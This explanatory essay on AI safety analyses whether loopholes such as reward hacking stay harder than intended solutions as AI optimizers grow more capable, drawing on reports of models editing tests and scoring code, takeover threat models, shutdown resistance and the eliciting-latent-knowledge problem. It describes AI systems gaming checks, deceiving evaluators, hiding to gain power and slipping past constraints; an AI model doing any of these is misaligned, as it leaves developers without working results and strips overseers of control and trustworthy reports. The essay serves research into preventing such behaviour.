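# Whether Loopholes Stay Harder Than Intended Solutions as AI Optimizers Grow More Capable

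## What a hardness margin is and how it could be lost

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score on a task without doing what the task's designer wanted. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent, an AI system that can read, edit and run files, to write a program, and supply automatic tests that the program has to pass. The agent can write a program that works, or it can edit the tests so that any program passes, which leaves the developer without usable software.

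The problem arises because developers can seldom measure what they want directly. They use stand-ins instead, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists the usual ones: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. The stand-in is called the proxy reward, and the score that would reflect what the designer wanted is the true reward. Much AI training uses reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and the training algorithm makes whatever scored well more likely. The algorithm uses only the proxy reward, so, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out, it reinforces a trick that satisfies the test just as it would reinforce a real solution.

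Researchers knew of the problem well before coding agents existed. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected about 60 cases. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and placing it was hard, so the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over.

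*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, is very close to the programming example. The agent works in a folder with four files: the problem, a template for the solution, a list of test cases and the script that runs them. It can edit all four. It may solve the problem, copy the expected answers into its program, or rewrite the script. The benchmark keeps a random 30% of the test cases (at most ten) out of the folder to catch programs that merely repeat known answers. Models also reward hack when nobody is trying to provoke it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models that changed the tests or the scoring code while METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, was measuring their skill at software development.

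A loophole is any way to pass the check without doing what the designer wanted, whether or not the agent knows this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise counts a solution as cheating in an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, even when it breaks no written rule and the model had no way to know it was cheating.

### Two costs and their ratio

The loophole was the easy route for the robot arm, but designers often count on the intended solution being easier. If the tests sit on a separate machine that the agent has no permission to enter, the agent would have to break in to tamper with them, and a developer may expect it to write the program because that is less trouble. Cold Takes' *Appendices: Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* considers a far more capable system, Alex, trained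 by an imagined company called Magma. Alex may occasionally have the chance to earn reward by flagrantly violating human expectations, but the text leaves open the possibility that "normal" ways of earning reward would still be consistently easier for it in computing power or time.

Write I(c) for the cost of the intended solution, an output that passes the check by doing what the designer wanted, and L(c) for the cost of the cheapest loophole. Both depend on c, the capability of the optimizer. An optimizer is any process that looks for outputs scoring well on a given check: a training algorithm, a trained agent, a search program. Capability is whatever lets it find solutions at lower cost, whether computation, knowledge, better methods or a wider range of actions. The hardness margin is then

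M(c) = L(c) / I(c)

When the hardness margin is above 1, the intended solution is easier than the loophole. The crossing point is the capability level at which the margin falls to 1 and the loophole becomes easier. "Hardness margin" is not an established term.

Cost has to include the attempts that fail. Software security has a worked-out version of this. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) models the price of finding flaws in software with the help of language models as

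cost per finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N_C · π_s)

where C_G is the cost of generating candidate flaws, C_V the cost of checking them, N_C the number of candidates and π_s the share that survive the check. Suppose a search spends $1,000 on generating 500 candidates and $4,000 on checking them, and 2% turn out to be real. That makes ten flaws at $500 each. A model that generates candidates ten times more cheaply brings the price down only to $410, because checking dominates. A model whose candidates are real 20% of the time brings it down to $50. So "a tenfold gain in capability" can mean very different things for L(c), and equally for I(c), depending on which stage the gain touches.

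Failed attempts matter in coding too. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined runs of one of the team's own coding models in a training environment that the team had already hardened against cheating. The model passed the tests in 60% of all runs, 41% of runs where it tampered with the scoring machinery, and 72% of runs where it looked for a ready-made solution. These are correlations, and the model may have tampered mostly when it was already stuck. Still, they suggest that in this environment tampering was an unreliable way to pass the tests and copying was a good one.

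L(c) is also a minimum. A designer who blocks the easiest loophole raises L(c) only to the hardness of the next easiest, which may be a close variant of the first. The essay *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that this is to be expected when some search is running for anything that meets the criterion and the domain is too rich for anyone to list every variant of the blocked option. A designer can list them all in tic-tac-toe, but not in a modern computer system. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which experimenters patched loopholes as a language model exploited them in simulated social settings, including drug patents and credit cards. When they extended training from 10 rounds to 100, the number of loopholes kept growing to the end, because many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. The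 experiment counted loopholes but did not measure their hardness. Most settings also reached their best scores early, and later exploits often scored low, so the patches may have made cheating less rewarding even where they failed to stop it.

A hardness margin means little unless one knows how many tasks share the flaw, because an optimizer that meets the same flaw in many tasks has to find it only once. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model hacks when the loophole takes less effort than the task, and measures effort by how early in its written reasoning the model has enough to collect the reward. In one of the paper's mathematics set-ups, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number, and a model trained there could collect the reward after a small part of its reasoning. This measures the effort of using a loophole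 the model has already identified, and finding one may take far more. If a loophole takes 1,000 hours to find and almost none to use, and honest work takes 10 hours per task, the margin on a single task is 100. Over 200 tasks, the search averages 5 hours per task, so the loophole takes less time than the honest work.

### The argument that the order reverses

The case against relying on a hardness margin runs as follows.

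Premise 1: The cost of a solution depends on who is searching for it.

Premise 2 is that as AI optimizers grow more capable, the effort required for the easiest loophole falls by a larger factor than the effort required for the intended solution.

Conclusion: As capability rises, the margin shrinks and eventually falls below 1, and the loophole becomes the cheaper route.

How hard a solution is to find depends on the optimizer searching for it. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2020 that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm, unable to find it, ends up closer to what the designer wanted. It does not follow that loopholes become easier to find at a faster rate than intended solutions as optimizers improve. A faster computer, for example, speeds up the search for both. Whether loopholes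 gain more from a given improvement is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from task to task.

Suppose an optimizer needs 10 hours of running time to find the intended solution and 1,000 hours to find the easiest loophole.

| Change in capability | Intended solution | Cheapest loophole | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 1,000 hours | 100 |
| Both become 50 times cheaper | 0.2 hours | 20 hours | 100 |
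| Task 2 times cheaper, loophole 500 times cheaper | 5 hours | 2 hours | 0.4 |

The uniform speed-up leaves the margin unchanged, but the loophole, which used to take six weeks of continuous running, now takes no more than a day. With the uneven gain, the loophole has become easier than the intended solution.

The same comparison can run over time. If the loophole's cost halves every a months and the intended solution's cost every b months, with a smaller than b, a margin that starts at M reaches 1 after

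log₂(M) / (1/a − 1/b) months

For M = 100, a = 4 and b = 6, the crossing comes after about 80 months. This time grows with the logarithm of the starting margin, so making the loophole ten times harder at the outset delays the crossing by only about 40 months. The halving times matter more. If honest work gets easier a little faster, with b = 5, the crossing comes after about 133 months. If the two rates are equal, it never comes, and if honest work gets easier faster than the loophole does, the margin widens.

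Even if Premise 2 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, because a ratio can fall forever without reaching 1. For example, if the margin were 5 + 95/c, with capability c starting at 1, it would start at 100 and shrink with every gain in capability, but it would never fall below 5. The conclusion also requires the loophole's difficulty to keep falling faster than the intended solution's until the gap closes. That might not happen if the loophole takes some minimum number of steps, however capable the optimizer is.

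One reason to think that L(c) falls faster than the difficulty of the intended solution is that L(c) is the minimum over a large and partly unknown collection of loopholes. An optimizer with new knowledge or tools needs only one flaw that the designer overlooked, while the intended solution still requires all the work of the task. The check, meanwhile, often stays the same. The Qwen Team makes the strong claim that no fixed reward function stays effective as the system trained on it grows more capable. But that claim covers only fixed reward functions, and designers can raise L(c). With a filter for badly made tasks and a monitor on the agent's actions, the team cut the share of benchmark tasks resolved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%. The *Bugonomics* model is about how language models might make finding and repairing flaws cheaper for defenders.

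Data on how capability grows in different fields provide only indirect evidence on the question. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human professional would need for tasks that the model completes on its own half of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) starts from an earlier finding that this horizon had doubled every 7 months since 2019 on software and research tasks, and possibly every 4 months in 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that other domains show similar exponential trends at very different levels. Similar rates at different levels would help preserve a margin, since a and b would be close and the crossing far away. But METR did not treat finding loopholes as a separate domain, and a time horizon does not measure the effort an optimizer needs to find a solution. Even similar trends leave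 the crossing point uncertain, because the difference between doubling times of 5 and 6 months moves it by more than four years.

We can't infer the answer from how often models cheat either, because a cheating rate depends on both the margin and how the optimizer chooses among the outputs it finds. By Rogero's account, the results on cheating rates for stronger models are mixed.

### Three ways of choosing an output

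Consider an optimizer that takes the first output that passes, such as a program that draws candidate solutions at random until one succeeds. Suppose one candidate in 10 is an honest solution and one in 1,000 is a loophole. Finding an honest solution then takes 10 draws on average and finding a loophole takes 1,000, so the margin, M, is 100. The chance that the first passing candidate is a loophole is 1/(M + 1), or about 1%, however fast the program draws. In this case the margin protects the designer by making a loophole unlikely on any one task, but the designer should still expect about a hundred loopholes over 10,000 tasks.

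An optimizer may instead weigh score against effort, for instance by subtracting a penalty for every hour of running time. If the loophole and the honest solution score the same, the faster one wins, so any margin above 1 is enough. If the loophole scores higher, it wins only when its extra score exceeds its extra penalty. For example, the penalty might be 0.1 points an hour, and the loophole might score 5 points more but take 1,000 hours against the honest solution's 10. The loophole's extra penalty is then 99 points, and the optimizer chooses the honest solution. After the uniform 50-fold speed-up, the loophole takes only 19.8 hours longer and its extra penalty is about 2 points, so it wins, although the margin is still 100. Protection under this rule depends on the difference between the two running times, and it survives a speed-up only if the designer raises the hourly penalty as running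 times fall.

The hardness margin gives no such protection against an optimizer that takes the highest score it can find within a budget, because effort then matters only as a limit. With a budget of 24 hours, a loophole that takes 1,000 hours is out of reach. If that falls to 20 hours and the loophole scores higher than the honest solution, an optimizer that searches thoroughly will pick it, whether the honest solution takes 5 hours or 12 minutes. If the time needed halves every 4 months for the loophole and every 6 months for the honest solution, the loophole fits into the 24-hour budget after about 22 months, when the margin is still near 29. The two don't become equally hard until almost five years later.

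If one in every 1,000 candidates is a loophole, a random pool of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of containing at least one loophole, and a random pool of 5,000 has more than a 99% chance.

All this depends on the loophole scoring higher. With plain pass/fail tests it usually doesn't, because a program that works and a program that cheats both pass. If the optimizer breaks ties at random, the odds of a cheat return to 1%. Graded scores are more dangerous because a cheat can outscore an honest solution. Wang and colleagues cite an AI system built to speed up code for graphics chips, which reached a hundredfold speed-up by exploiting the evaluation code to bypass the correctness check. A loophole also scores higher whenever the honest solution is too hard for the optimizer to find. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), none of 13 models cheated less when the honest work grew harder and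 the loopholes stayed the same.

The most careful analysis of choosing by highest score concerns best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, asked when a larger N lowers the true reward. Let u be the rank of an answer's score among all the answers the model might give, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at that rank. The expected true reward is then

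V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

The factor N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. V(N) can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are on average worse than lower-scoring ones. A loophole confined to the top thousandth of answers has little effect until N approaches a thousand, when sampling becomes likely to find it.

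A larger budget does not always do harm. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an independent random error, and that the true reward has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare, more samples keep helping. If extreme errors are common enough (heavy tails), the highest scores eventually reflect error alone, and best-of-N does no better than a random pick. In public data from several domains, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. But the data could easily miss rare loopholes, because it held only 32 answers per question. A loophole that turns up once in 1,000 answers would appear in only about 3% of such pools. Gui and colleagues also warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

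Arbital's *Context disaster* describes choice by highest score in more general terms. Among the policies it can find and carry out, an AI system picks the one that scores highest under its own goal. Suppose its goal is to produce smiles. While it has few options, it can make people smile only by doing its job well, so its best policy is one that humans like. With more options, the best policy for the same goal might be to administer heroin or make realistic models of smiling faces. Here too, how hard a policy is to find or carry out affects only whether it is available, not how it ranks.

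How far real systems choose this way is debatable. The essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argues that an agent need not search all plans for the one its evaluator rates highest. The agent could predict that this search would probably select a plan that fools the evaluator, and decide not to use it. Designers can also change the selection rule. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and gives an alternative that treats uncertain scores pessimistically and, under the paper's assumptions, does not get worse with more computation.

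A more radical position is that no design should depend on the margin. *Omni Test* proposes asking whether any advanced AI system would still be safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome, and treating a bad answer as a bug. In the terms used above, the test sets L(c) to zero. On this view, a system that is searching for a way around its safeguards is badly designed, even if its designers feel sure the search will fail. The essay keeps estimates of what an agent can actually do as a second line of defense in case the design fails. A hardness margin is one such estimate, and it is useful in that role as long as the loophole stays beyond the optimizer's budget.

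## Constraints meant to make a takeover harder than the assigned task

The hardness margin matters most when the loophole is a takeover, in which an AI system seizes control from humanity because that would help with its assigned task. The usual example is a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make more if it had all the world's resources and nobody could switch it off.

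titotal (2022), in *Chaining the evil genie*, argued that designers can make this unlikely by adding constraints to the goal. titotal, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, was responding to a familiar kind of exchange. Someone proposes a goal, and a critic thinks of a way for a powerful AI system to satisfy it disastrously. The first person adds a constraint, the critic finds a way around it, and after a few rounds they conclude that the project is hopeless. titotal points out that this conclusion needs a further premise, which he calls the unbeatability hypothesis: the probability of a successful takeover never falls below some high level, however many constraints the designers add. If instead the first constraint lowers the probability from 99% to 90% and the second lowers it to 80%, the exchange is more like debugging a program, and the designers should keep going.

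His own argument has four steps:

1. Without constraints, a system needs some level of capability, X, to take over the world. With constraints it needs a higher level, Y.
2. Designers can add enough constraints to push Y far above X, and above any level that people would call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most kinds of mental work.
3. More capable systems are harder to build, so early AGI systems will probably fall below Y.
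4. Designers can therefore make a takeover by an early AGI system very unlikely.

titotal compares the constraints to broken legs. With training he could probably finish a marathon, but not in under two hours with broken legs.

titotal claims a margin only over a limited range of capability. A system above Y could take over despite its constraints, and titotal doesn't claim that Y can exceed every level of capability. Even if loopholes get easier at a faster rate than honest work, as the case against hardness margins assumes, early systems might still be safe because they come before loopholes become the easier option. The gap between X and Y would be of little use if systems crossed it within days. titotal thinks such a jump unlikely, and adds that constraints can also make it harder for a system to improve itself.

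A system with a time limit tied to a computer clock might tamper with the clock. He also limits the argument to the choice of goal. Whether training would give a system that goal is a separate problem, usually called inner alignment.

### Bounded goals, time limits and a death counter

Constraints can protect people by making a takeover too hard to carry out, which is what Y measures, or by making it less attractive than the assigned task, even to a system that could manage it. titotal relies on both, and the effect of his three devices depends on how an optimizer chooses among its options.

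He first suggests bounded goals, such as having a system in charge of a paperclip factory build exactly one paperclip. The system gains nothing from conquering the world, because the factory can already make the paperclip. An optimizer that takes the first plan that works will very probably use the factory if conquering the world is much harder. An optimizer that weighs score against effort will also use the factory, because both plans earn the same score and the factory takes less work.

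An optimizer that maximizes expected score may keep working after its task is almost certainly done. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* describes an enchanted broomstick told to fill a cauldron. Its cameras or memory might be faulty, so it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Another bucket of water always makes this slightly more likely, so the broomstick floods the workshop. Similarly, a system that is 99.9% sure it has made its paperclip could raise its expected score by up to 0.1% of the maximum by seizing resources to check and guard the paperclip.

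titotal estimates that capping the goal at a trillion paperclips still lowers the expected value of a takeover by about 50 orders of magnitude. Without the cap, a takeover could be worth trying even if its chance of success were barely above one in 10⁵⁰. With the cap, if honest production reaches a trillion 90% of the time and a failed takeover produces nothing, a takeover has to succeed more than 90% of the time to score higher. The cap therefore deters a system unless it is almost sure to win. It also deters less once the paperclips exist, because the system may then lose little if a takeover fails.

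Even a small penalty for effort would outweigh the last 0.1%, which suggests building systems that stop when a result is good enough. *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objects that a lazy system might find it just as easy to build a harder-working one to do the job. An effort penalty that covers only the system's own work would not prevent this. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the same site, adds that a more capable system achieves more with the same effort, so laziness rules out less as capability grows. The page also predicts that training a system to hold back would produce only a "surface patch" that fails at superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond human level. This is not an experimental result, and titotal's argument is about earlier systems.

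titotal's second device is a time limit, such as the goal of making as many paperclips as possible in one minute. A system might be able to build a factory of tiny self-copying machines, but probably not in a minute. A limit also makes it harder to deceive people for long. A system with a month to run can't spend 20 years pretending to be harmless while it gathers strength.

A time limit, unlike a bounded goal, works directly against an optimizer that takes the highest score within its budget, because it shrinks the budget. Designers can set the limit anywhere between the time the task needs and the time a takeover needs. Suppose a system would need a year for a takeover and an hour for its task, and that the takeover time halves every 4 months and the task time every 6 months. A fixed limit of one day then rules out the takeover for about 34 months. Designers who kept shortening the limit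 to match the task could rule it out for about 13 years.

To do that, they would need good estimates of both times. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can do almost 17 hours of human-speed thinking in a minute. Physical steps such as building machines may not speed up nearly as much, which would help preserve the gap between the two times.

A time limit stops the system from adding to its score, but it doesn't stop the effects of what the system has already done. titotal himself raises the possibility of self-copying machines with no off switch, which would keep running after the system shut down. He also notes that a system told to make a billion paperclips might hide and gain power first, so that nobody could switch it off before it finished.

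*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a way of training agents that would make resisting shutdown less attractive to them, but no harder. The agents learn to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent may prefer making ten paperclips in an hour to making five, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes its expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

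The third device is a death counter. The system earns nothing if its actions have caused a human death, and it can't cancel that death by saving other people. titotal argues that subjugating humanity is far harder if nobody can be killed. Even a plan to freeze everyone or keep their brains in jars would probably go wrong at least once. Rough arithmetic supports this. If a plan puts 7 billion people at independent risk, each person's risk of death has to be about one in ten billion for an even chance that nobody dies.

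A working death counter would protect people under all three ways of choosing, because it lowers the score of a takeover as well as making one harder. But the counter can have loopholes too. In one of titotal's versions, it triggers when an action has more than about a 90% chance of causing a death. A system could then take a hundred actions with a 5% chance each without triggering the counter, even though the chance of at least one death would be over 99%. Another version deals with this by estimating, every ten minutes, whether the system's actions so far, taken together, have caused a death, but the system might still corrupt the estimate. titotal accepts that the counter is much trickier to implement than his other devices, but thinks it would be good enough if it caught most deaths.

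He then combines all three. His sample goal is to build at most a million paperclips for under $10,000 within a year, without causing anyone's death or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years. The one-year deadline prevents the system from hiding indefinitely, and the condition on deaths rules out machines that would later kill people.

titotal invites readers to find a loophole in this goal, imagine his fix, find another loophole, and ask whether the last one is much harder than the first. If so, he says, the unbeatability hypothesis remains unproven. That is true, but it doesn't show that the goal is safe. What matters is the cost of the cheapest loophole, and any loophole that a reader finds gives only an upper limit on that cost. A more capable searcher may find an easier one.

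### Why patches fail when the options widen

Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy gives a reason to expect this. The two conditions already mentioned are a search for anything that meets the criterion and a domain too rich to list every variant of a blocked plan. *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a third, which is that the designers can't specify exactly what they value in that domain. In chess they can, because the rules define a win, so a chess program doesn't need endless patches to define winning.

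The essay's main example is a system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. With more computing power, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalize every drug on the official list. Its next plans are to invent a new drug, build a separate machine that gives people heroin, pay humans to do it, and run advertisements that persuade people to take it. The programmers widen the penalty after each plan, until the system goes back to taking out the garbage. It then becomes capable enough to prevent further changes to its goal, and finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of natural opiates.

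In symbols, the system starts with a utility function U₁, which gives a score to every outcome, and its best available plan is X₁. The programmers dislike X₁, so they subtract a penalty P₁ that covers it:

U₂ = U₁ − P₁

The best available plan under U₂ looks acceptable, but the programmers could test the patch P₁ only against the plans available at the time. A more capable system can find new plans, and some of them share the feature that made X₁ score so well but fall just outside P₁. One of these becomes the new best plan, X₂. Good behavior after a patch is therefore weak evidence of how the same patch will work on a more capable system.

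This is a serious problem for the second step of titotal's argument, because designers who judge Y by testing today's systems may put it much too high. But it doesn't affect all his constraints equally. A time limit applies to every plan, including plans nobody has thought of. If the limit is one minute, the closest permitted alternative to a one-year takeover is one that takes just under a minute, which may be far beyond the system. A death counter leaves closer alternatives, such as subjugating people without killing them or without the counter registering the deaths.

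A commenter named Paul agreed that patching a goal in this way looks "totally doomed," but doubted that reasonable people would build such a system. He took the problem as evidence against giving AI systems explicit goals to maximize, and had in mind agents that choose actions by whether people would approve of them. According to the reply, the disagreement was about whether advanced systems will choose the maximum over a rich set of options, and Paul's agents would turn out to be maximizing too once someone worked out their design in more detail.

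### Safety without guesses about capability

Yudkowsky's (2016) Arbital article *Omnipotence test for AI safety* rejects relying on such constraints for safety at all, because a system should stay safe even with unlimited knowledge and power. The article compares a system that fails this test to rocket software that crashes when four planets line up. NASA engineers would fix the bug even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, because they would take the crash as a sign of a more general fault in the program. Likewise, guesses about what an AI system can't discover or do shouldn't be "load-bearing" parts of the case for its safety.

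For example, a plan in which programmers watch for sudden gains in capability and press a pause button assumes that they can react in time. A design that passes the test would have the system detect the gain itself and pause until the programmers approved. The essay also recommends allowing only approved kinds of plans, since forbidding bad plans one by one leaves every new option open by default.

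titotal's time limit would fail the test, since an agent that can bring about any outcome doesn't need more than a minute. A bounded goal would fail if the agent kept trying to raise its probability of success. A death counter might do better, because it could still make killing unattractive to an agent that found killing easy, but an agent with unlimited options could subjugate everyone without a single death. titotal starts from the opposite assumption, that every system has tasks beyond its ability and that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics.

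Paul also objected to part of the test. He asked whether a system made of many parts had to be safe even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. He didn't expect such large gaps to open unnoticed, and he thought designers could rely on a small gap if they could say fairly precisely how small it had to be. The reply was that the design should then detect when one part gets too far ahead, and limit it or shut down. These positions are compatible if designers can measure the gap, but titotal offers no way to measure Y or to tell when a system is nearing it.

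### Whether constraints fail together

In the comments on titotal's essay, a reader called Lumpyproletariat disputed the claim that adding constraints can make a takeover as hard as designers like. The commenter argued that adding pikemen, archers and walls could not make medieval France impossible to invade, because an invader with a method from outside medieval warfare would get past all of them. The commenter also argued that all the constraints people think of will share weaknesses because they come from the same culture and species. For example, if an attacker has a 50% chance of breaching a red brick wall, adding a blue brick wall doesn't lower the chance to 25%.

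Suppose a system has a 50% chance of getting past each of ten constraints. If the chances are independent, it gets past all ten about 0.1% of the time. But if a single method has a 30% chance of defeating all ten, the system's chance of getting past them all is at least 30%. Adding ten more constraints with the same weakness would not lower that chance, but adding one that stops this method half the time would lower it to about 15%.

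Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for training AI systems to be safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three easiest to add to current training, including the standard method of rewarding answers that human raters prefer, shared almost all their weaknesses. The comparison rests on their own judgment, which they call exploratory, and not on experiments.

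Dung and Mai think one of the seven conditions, very high or suddenly increasing capability, could be a problem for most of the methods. If titotal's constraints have the same weakness, they could all hold for a weak system and all fail for a strong one. Suppose designers think a new system is equally likely to be weak or strong in this sense. Each constraint then has a 50% chance of failing, and the chance that all ten fail together is also 50%.

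titotal replied that conquering medieval France in one second, including preparation, is about as close to impossible as a task can get. This shows that a single extreme constraint can be enough, but not that many moderate ones add up. He also said that the comparison treats AI as an alien invader when "we're the ones who build the damn things." If the French had had access to the brains of the invading army, they could easily have restrained it. That is a real advantage if designers can use their access to find constraints with different weaknesses. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought that a few carefully chosen constraints would work better than a large pile, and the arithmetic supports him when the pile has a weakness in common.

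Lumpyproletariat and titotal also disagreed about how capable early AGI systems would be. Lumpyproletariat thought speed alone could make a system superintelligent. titotal replied that a fast system would still need to be competent in areas outside its training, and that people underestimate how hard it would be to defeat humanity.

### The price of tight constraints

A one-second limit would also rule out most useful work. A commenter named Mauricio made the more general objection that severe constraints produce safe systems that aren't very capable. A system that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning. One with only small goals can't solve a problem that nobody knows how to break into small pieces, which limits titotal's suggestion of dividing complex tasks into shorter ones.

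titotal answered that developers have strong reasons of their own to avoid dangerous systems, including lawsuits and regulation, and will accept constraints that aren't too burdensome. He added that even loose constraints help, such as a cap of a trillion paperclips or a time limit of 100 years. These would interfere little with useful work, but a century could easily be long enough for a takeover. They reduce what a system could gain from a takeover without making one much harder, so they are likely to stop only systems that doubt they would succeed. Mauricio remained unsure whether designers could constrain long-term, large-scale planning much without making it useless.

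*If Anyone Builds It* argues that companies won't build lazy systems because users want their requests done well and hard-working systems earn more money. Dung and Mai use "safety tax" to mean the capability or money lost by making a system safe. In their comparison, the two methods with the fewest weaknesses also had the highest safety tax. One is to build systems that explain and answer questions but don't pursue goals, and these systems would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future. The other is to have people break every training task into smaller parts for weaker AI systems to solve, which is very expensive.

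## Penalties meant to make honest reporting the cheapest answer

titotal's constraints limit what a system can do once it is running. Designers can also put a price on effort during training, so that the training algorithm favors the cheaper of two ways to pass a test. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked whether such a price could make an AI system answer honestly when people can't check its answers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organization, published their work. The intended solution is an answer that reflects what the system has worked out, and the loophole is an answer that people would believe.

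### Two ways to answer questions about a diamond

Their example is the SmartVault, an imagined building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system runs it. At the core of the system is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve.

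The search could find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But the predictor could not have predicted that video correctly without taking the tampering into account. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model uses but doesn't show in its output. If people could draw it out, they could find out whether the diamond is still in the room by asking.

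To do this, the designers add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on scenes so simple that people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would answer all the questions about these scenes correctly.

A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations represents the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. If a robber steals the diamond and leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

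### Why better questions don't settle it

Designers could look for training questions on which the two reporters disagree. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person run the vault, try to fool another person, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the question wrong, but one that simulates someone checking all 100 flaws gets it right. The second reporter is still a human simulator, and it would fail later if the system exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

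AI assistants could teach people more, helping them label harder scenes. But training an assistant to explain everything the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor. The loophole designers have to beat is therefore a strong simulator that reasons as well as it can with everything people could learn within the training budget.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. They used causal influence diagrams, which show how facts in a situation affect others, what an agent can observe and what earns it reward. One of their examples is a system that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. An engineer supplies the training labels, and all of them are right. The system could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ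 only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem covers training methods that don't distinguish between agents that perform equally well. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, such a method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this. A companion result shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible imitates the evaluator.

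A penalty on resource use is a preference among agents that perform equally well, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem shows why designers need some such preference, but not whether this penalty would favor honesty. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, which leaves out the difference in concepts that could make honest translation take more resources.

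With a penalty, the training algorithm looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

errors + λ · cost

where "errors" is the average number of wrong answers per question and λ sets how heavily cost counts. If all the labels are right, both reporters have the same score, so the cheaper one wins. Wrong labels favor the simulator, because it copies people's mistakes. Suppose the simulator costs more, and λ makes the extra cost equivalent to 0.01 errors per question. The translator then wins as long as people mislabel fewer than 1% of the questions.

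### Penalizing complexity

To make this comparison, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables, or nodes, in which each node's probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it. A person's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag." The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator has to convert the predictor's nodes into the person's.

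A penalty on complexity favors the reporter with the shorter description, and description length can also indicate how long a search would take to find that reporter. There is good reason to expect the honest reporter, a direct translator, to be the shorter one. It needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, whereas a human simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world, including how its concepts relate and how to reason with them. Designers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need nearly all of that picture.

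The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the translator's description may get longer, while the simulator's doesn't because its length depends on the human model, which stays the same. Suppose the reporter has to output the number of people in a room. The definition of a person may be fairly short if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but it gets longer with molecules, then atoms, then physical fields. At some point it could be longer than the whole human model.

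Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic and can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to interpret. They also reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails, so their counterexamples show only that a penalty could select the simulator.

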